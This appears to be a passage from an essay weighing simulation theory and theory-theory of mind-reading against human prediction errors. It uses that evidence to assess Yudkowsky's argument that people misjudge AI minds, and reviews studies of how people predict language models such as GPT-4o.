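These results are a problem for Goldman because his theory gives a person's own mind priority. If errors run in both directions, people may handle their own beliefs and other people's in much the same way, as many theory-theorists think. De Vignemont and Mercier argue that simulation can nevertheless produce both kinds of error. To simulate the Smurf, a viewer has to pretend to believe that the ball is behind the screen. That belief is then in her own mind, labelled as his. She may lose the label and take the belief for her own, or the belief may guide what she does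 even though she keeps the label. De Vignemont and Mercier compare the first case to catching someone else's anxiety without realising where it came from.

Another difficulty with this explanation is that if quarantine fails as often as egocentric errors suggest, altercentric errors should be common too. But a person who absorbed false beliefs just by understanding them would be easy to mislead, and natural selection should have worked against that. The effects in these experiments were also weak. Samson's participants made more mistakes in only two of three experiments, both of which required them to switch between the figure's view and their own. In the other, they never had to take the figure's view, and the extra mistakes disappeared, leaving only a small delay. In the Smurf study, a conflict between the Smurf's belief and the viewer's did not slow people down. So either quarantine works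 much better in one direction than the other, which simulation theory would have to explain, or many egocentric errors have some other cause.

More recent experiments found that another person's false belief can affect where people search. Participants saw an object buried in a sandbox and later moved to a new place. When they looked for it themselves, they erred towards the old place if another person falsely believed it was still there, but not if that person knew it had moved. This error would be expected if participants had simulated the false belief. But working out what the other person believed may also have kept the old place in their minds, whether they used simulation or a theory to do it.

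### Errors that separate the theories

The table shows how each theory can explain the main kinds of error.

| Error | How simulation explains it | How theory-theory explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing one's own knowledge or opinion to others | One's own beliefs leak in | One's own beliefs serve as evidence about others |
| Projecting a passing state, such as thirst | The thirsty mind runs the simulation | Thirst makes one kind of suffering easier to think of |
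| Missing an oddity that one shares with others | Wrong inputs, or a mind in the wrong state | The theory doesn't include the oddity |
| Giving an answer that matches neither mind, as with the red bead | Needs a false belief about minds to select the inputs | The theory contains a false rule |
| Letting another's false belief affect one's own actions | The pretend belief escapes | Thinking about the belief draws attention to it |

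The first row contains most of the errors that psychologists have studied, and both theories can explain them. Bazinger and Kühberger therefore call for new methods to tell the two apart in *Is social projection based on simulation or theory?* (2012). Projected thirst fits simulation a little more naturally, because thirst is a state of the predictor's body, not a belief about other people. If it does come from simulation, the fact that people apparently didn't project it onto a political opponent would suggest that they simulate those they see as similar and judge others in some other way.

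Errors like the red bead give the clearest support to theory-theory. An oddity that the predictor shares with the people she is predicting can also distinguish the theories if she has just had the same experience, because she then has both the right inputs and the right state of mind. The people who received a real offer of $5 to dance were nearly in this position. They had just felt the effect of the offer themselves, and still predicted that other people would be bolder.

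## What the human evidence means for the AI risk argument

Yudkowsky's argument about artificial minds treats simulation as the way people understand one another. The errors of married couples, and of children guessing the colour of a bead, suggest that people also use beliefs about how minds work. Setting the argument out in steps makes it easier to see how much this matters:

1. People predict other minds mainly by imagining themselves in the other's place and seeing how they would respond.
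2. This gives the right answer only if the other mind would respond as theirs does.
3. All humans share the same basic mental design.
4. So empathic prediction works among humans.
5. An artificial mind need not share that design, and possible designs vary so widely that nobody should expect it to.
6. So empathic prediction does not work for artificial minds.
7. People use it on them anyway, often without noticing.
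8. So people will misjudge artificial minds, and will often think too early that they understand them.

"Works" in premise 4 can mean either that empathic prediction is reliable among humans (the absolute reading) or only that it is more reliable for humans than for artificial minds, and may be poor for both (the comparative reading). The phrase "works fine" in the 2008 chapter suggests the absolute reading, although the comparison with having no idea at all softens it.

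The warning in step 8 doesn't depend on premise 4 on either reading, because it follows from the argument's claims about machines and about people's habits. Premise 4 helps explain the habit, since people would naturally trust a method that had usually worked. But they might use it just as much if they had nothing better.

### Which premises the errors damage

The human experiments are not evidence against the claim of shared design (premise 3). Van Boven's mug owners and buyers differed only in whether they had happened to receive a mug, yet they mispredicted each other's prices.

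The human evidence weakens the step from shared design to successful prediction. A predictor also has to set aside what she knows and imagine a state she isn't in, and people do both badly. Even people who do both well may mispredict someone else's tastes and opinions, because individuals differ. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, strangers could barely predict each other's opinions. The absolute reading therefore fails as a general claim. It holds better where people face the same situation with the same information and most of them react alike, as when Fischhoff's uninformed students guessed one another's answers to within a few points.

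Premise 1 is also too strong, because the couples knew a good deal about each other that they could not have inferred from their own opinions. Premise 7 is in doubt too, because people who were cold or thirsty did not reliably project those feelings onto a political opponent. If a difference in politics can stop projection, the difference between a human and a machine might also stop it.

None of these experiments tests the comparative reading, since none of them included a machine.

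### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2007

Yudkowsky knew about many of these errors and had described them in blog posts in October 2007, nine months before *Humans in Funny Suits*. *Illusion of Transparency* argues that people overestimate how much sense they are making to others because they know what their own words mean. In an experiment by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, speakers saw a picture showing which meaning to convey, then read out an ambiguous sentence such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle". They thought listeners understood them 72% of the time, but listeners did so only 61% of the time. *Double Illusion of Transparency* adds that an explainer may read her own meaning into a listener's reply, and so think he has understood when he has only rephrased her words.

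In *Self-Anchoring*, Yudkowsky uses the small-candle experiment to argue that people have to model others with their own brains, and that "pieces of you leak into your visualization of the Other". He mentions anchoring and contamination as explanations, and thinks the outcome is the same either way. He adds that an AI with fast access to its own memory might avoid the leak by building a separate simulated visual cortex to work out what a human sees.

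*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* suggests an evolutionary reason for some of the errors. Yudkowsky supposes that human ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, in which everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was. When a modern biologist tells a lay audience that evolution is the "simplest explanation", he takes for granted a respect for simplicity that they never learned, so he decides they are idiots and they decide he is arrogant.

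The posts could be consistent with "works fine, as an adaptive instinct" if the instinct worked in small bands and failed once people began to specialise. But hunter-gatherers also got hungry at different times, and only the finder of the oasis knew where it was, so this explanation accounts for the biologist better than for empathy gaps or the hidden candle. It also implies that successful prediction depends on shared knowledge as well as shared design, and the 2008 argument plays down the role of shared knowledge. The explanation is still a conjecture, because nobody can measure how well those bands predicted one another.

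The dates suggest that Yudkowsky did not change his mind. The chapter existed in draft by August 2006, before the posts, and after them he wrote that empathic inference works for humans "more or less". He had just described how regularly people misread each other, so he could hardly have meant that they read each other reliably, and the comparative reading is fairer. He could have made this clearer by mentioning people's errors in the chapter, where he claimed that the method works.

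### Differences that better information cannot fix

In *Generalizing From One Example* (2009), Scott Alexander puts more weight on differences between human minds. He takes the term "typical mind fallacy" from his former professor David Berman, who used it for the belief that everyone else's mind has the same structure as one's own. Berman's example was a nineteenth-century dispute over whether people see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. Francis Galton settled it with surveys showing that some people had vivid mental images and others had none. Each group had assumed that everyone was like them. Alexander puts the share of people who cannot form mental images at about 3%.

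Someone who has never had a mental image cannot correctly simulate someone who has them, however much he knows about that person's situation. Yudkowsky could call this difference a minor variation, like the smoothness of a robin's feathers. But the errors described in the 2007 posts come from feeding the wrong information into machinery that people share, while this error occurs even with the right information because the machinery itself gives a different result.

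Most of Alexander's other evidence is personal. Noise distresses him, and he thought a housemate's insistence on neatness was just a quirk until he realised that mess might affect her as noise affected him. As a schoolteacher, he tried the creative lessons he would have loved as a pupil, but they failed, while methods similar to those he had hated were successful. We can't tell from these stories how common such mistakes are, but the remedy he draws from them matters for the argument about AI. He concludes that he should have trusted existing statistics on teaching methods over his own reactions.

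### Three ways to take the errors

One response is that the human errors make the warning stronger. Even couples who had been together for years rarely predicted each other's answers exactly. Reminding Dutch students that a listener knew less than they did failed to reduce their bias, so a person who sincerely says that a machine is nothing like her may still predict its behavior as if it were like her. A machine could also differ from her in knowledge, state, tastes and design all at once. If projection often fails when only one of these differs, it should fail more often when all of them do. But this reasoning also makes machines less of a special case, because the warning then applies to other minds in general, with AI as the most extreme example.

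Another response is that the errors weaken the contrast between humans and machines. The couples did best when they asked each other, and Helzer reports that peers often predict a person's behavior better than the person does. People seem to learn much of what they know about one another by watching and asking, and neither requires a similar mind. They could learn about a machine in the same way. Yudkowsky thought that a brain unlike one's own might take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel, but people predict one another without understanding each other's brains. However, what people learn about one human helps them predict the next because humans are alike, and a lesson about one AI system may not carry over to its successor. Yudkowsky was also warning about minds that nobody had built yet, so people could not learn about them by watching or asking.

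A defender of the original argument can reply that the errors don't weaken it, because experimenters ask only about things on which people might differ. The Stanford students disagreed about how many of their peers would wear the sandwich board, but presumably all of them took for granted that others would understand the request, might feel foolish walking round in a sign, and would not enjoy letting the experimenter down. Shared design would explain such agreement, and the pulp artist's insect is an example of someone assuming a shared design where there is none. This is the best defence of the comparative reading, but it is hard to test because nobody has counted the predictions people get right. Some of the agreement may also come from a shared language and upbringing, and a machine could pick up some of that from human writing.

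### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

By 2023, researchers had begun running experiments on whether people can learn to predict machines. In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect AI to struggle with whatever people struggle with. According to the trial's public registration (Raux 2023), online participants earned money for solving multiple-choice questions from standardised mathematics tests and for predicting how others would do on them.

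Participants expected the AI to do worse on questions that humans find harder, but its results had no correlation with human difficulty. Participants also drew the same inferences from its answers as they would have drawn from a person's. If a person gets an easy sum wrong, it makes sense to doubt that they can do a hard one, but the same inference about this AI was a mistake. So people can watch a machine closely and still draw the wrong conclusions about it, because they interpret its behavior as if it were a human's.

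*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied such inferences on a larger scale. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. In one failure they report, Meta's Llama-2 correctly followed a series of position changes in a football team, so people became more confident that it would solve a very similar puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

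Vafa and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict people's beliefs, then scored those beliefs against the real answers of eight language models. For each question, y is 1 if the language model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the believed chance that it is right:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The first part of the score rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A user relies on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), so a larger α suits a more cautious user. When α was 1, a threshold of 50%, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 better than any other model tested. At a threshold of 99% they fitted it worst, which Vafa and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models can inspire false confidence. But the average scores at that threshold, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. This means that, for every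 model, people saw a little over a 60% chance of a right answer on questions the model would get wrong. The evidence that people's confidence is misplaced is therefore stronger than the evidence that the problem grows with capability.

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues compared predictions about language models with predictions about people. Participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a human or an AI had given them. Their confidence matched the humans' later answers better than the models'. Because participants did not know which they were judging, their attitudes to machines cannot explain the difference. The same expectations fit humans better, as the comparative reading implies. But the test covered only two kinds of question, and the human answers came from 15 people.

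### Projecting one's own choices onto GPT-4o

People in those studies relied on their idea of what humans find hard, not necessarily on what they found hard themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) directly tested whether people project their own choices onto AI. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when told to decide for a human user. They earned a bonus if they came within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows six of the decisions.

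| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Give a stranger some of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
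| Guess two thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine decisions, the average prediction was closer to GPT-4o's choice than the human average was, but it covered at most about a fifth of the distance. On the first bet, it was farther from GPT-4o's choice than the human average was. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, meaning that people overestimate how much the machine's choices resemble those of people in general.

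Participants also projected their own preferences. For every ten extra tokens a participant gave away or bet, she predicted that GPT-4o would give or bet three to five more. Her generosity also predicted her answer to a new giving problem that she had not faced herself, so she was not just repeating remembered answers. He and colleagues count any such link as a misperception, but by Dawes's argument some of it may be sensible. Someone who thinks GPT-4o copies the average person can treat her own choice as weak evidence of what the average person would choose.

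In September 2025, another 300 people made the same decisions but predicted other people's choices instead. On average across the decisions, the link between participants' own choices and their predictions was 87% as strong for GPT-4o as for humans. Premise 7 therefore still stands, at least for GPT-4o, despite the doubt raised by the studies of political opponents. But the participants who predicted GPT-4o's choices had been told that it was choosing for a human user, which gave them a reason to expect human-like choices. They would not have that reason with every artificial mind.

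The projection was about equally strong in both experiments, but the predictions were less accurate for GPT-4o. The average prediction of how much would be given from 100 tokens was off by 4 tokens for other people and 17 for GPT-4o. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the errors were 1 and 41 percentage points. These averages make the predictions about humans look more accurate than they were, because individual errors can cancel out. Combining each average error with the spread of the predictions gives a typical individual error on the giving problem of about 21 tokens for people and 31 for GPT-4o. Across all nine decisions, the typical error was between 1.3 and 2.2 times as large for GPT-4o as for people.

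Projection worked better for humans than for this machine, which is consistent with the comparative reading, but individuals were not very accurate about humans either. He and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because the two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age and other respects.

They also use a model to show how such errors could do harm. Suppose a woman who decides a matter herself, without looking into it, typically misses her best choice by 10 points. She believes an AI's errors are half their actual size. If the AI misses by 21 points, she expects 10.5 and decides for herself. If a better version misses by 19, she expects 9.5 and lets it decide. Her typical miss then rises from 10 points to 19, because the AI has improved enough for her to rely on it but is still less accurate than she is.

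### Whether experience helps

If people could easily learn to predict machines, frequent AI users should have predicted them better. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced users projected less or predicted GPT-4o more accurately. This is weak evidence against learning, because people who use a chatbot to draft emails have little reason to notice how it would play a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people still expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated after seeing direct evidence that they were not.

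According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people may overestimate AI after seeing strong benchmark scores, but they may also turn against an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if it does better than a human forecaster. The paper cites a 2026 study by Marcoccia and colleagues in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Projecting oneself onto the machine does not obviously explain either the excessive trust or the aversion, so premise 7 is at best part of the reason people misjudge AI.

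It is less clear how much training could help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) take a hopeful view in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Couples predicted each other better when they asked the right questions, and someone who saw GPT-4o's answers to a few problems about giving would probably predict its next answer better. The experiments so far show that ordinary use alone does not teach people to predict AI better.

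### Systems that learn from human writing

There is some reason to expect language models to respond as a person would. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, and their makers then train them to be useful assistants. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) adds that designers deliberately make current systems mimic human behaviour. Such systems are not random picks from all possible minds, so applying premise 5 to them requires an argument.

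*The New Associationism* (2026), a paper about what deep learning implies for theories of human learning, nevertheless calls today's AI systems "profoundly different from human minds in their training and functioning". This difference alone does not restore premise 5, because empathic prediction requires the other mind to give the same responses, and a sufficiently good imitation of a person would do that however it worked internally.

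GPT-4o did not imitate people well enough. It gave away nearly twice as much as people did but hardly ever cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a combination few participants are likely to have expected. It is also an old model, and He and colleagues accept that later ones may choose more as people expect. They think self-projection will last longer than this mismatch, because users with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same answer, and those predictions cannot all be right.

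Training AI systems on human writing may also make people project onto them more. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites work by Epley and others on why people fall back on self-knowledge when they try to understand an unfamiliar agent, and argues that AI experts are prone to this too. Earlier experiments found that people project more onto those who seem similar to them, and a system that writes fluently about its plans and worries seems more similar than a chess computer does. But its fluency is a poor guide to how it will choose, and it may sound just as human in situations where it no longer chooses as a person would. An experiment could test whether fluency alone makes people project more by varying how human a system sounds while keeping its choices the same.
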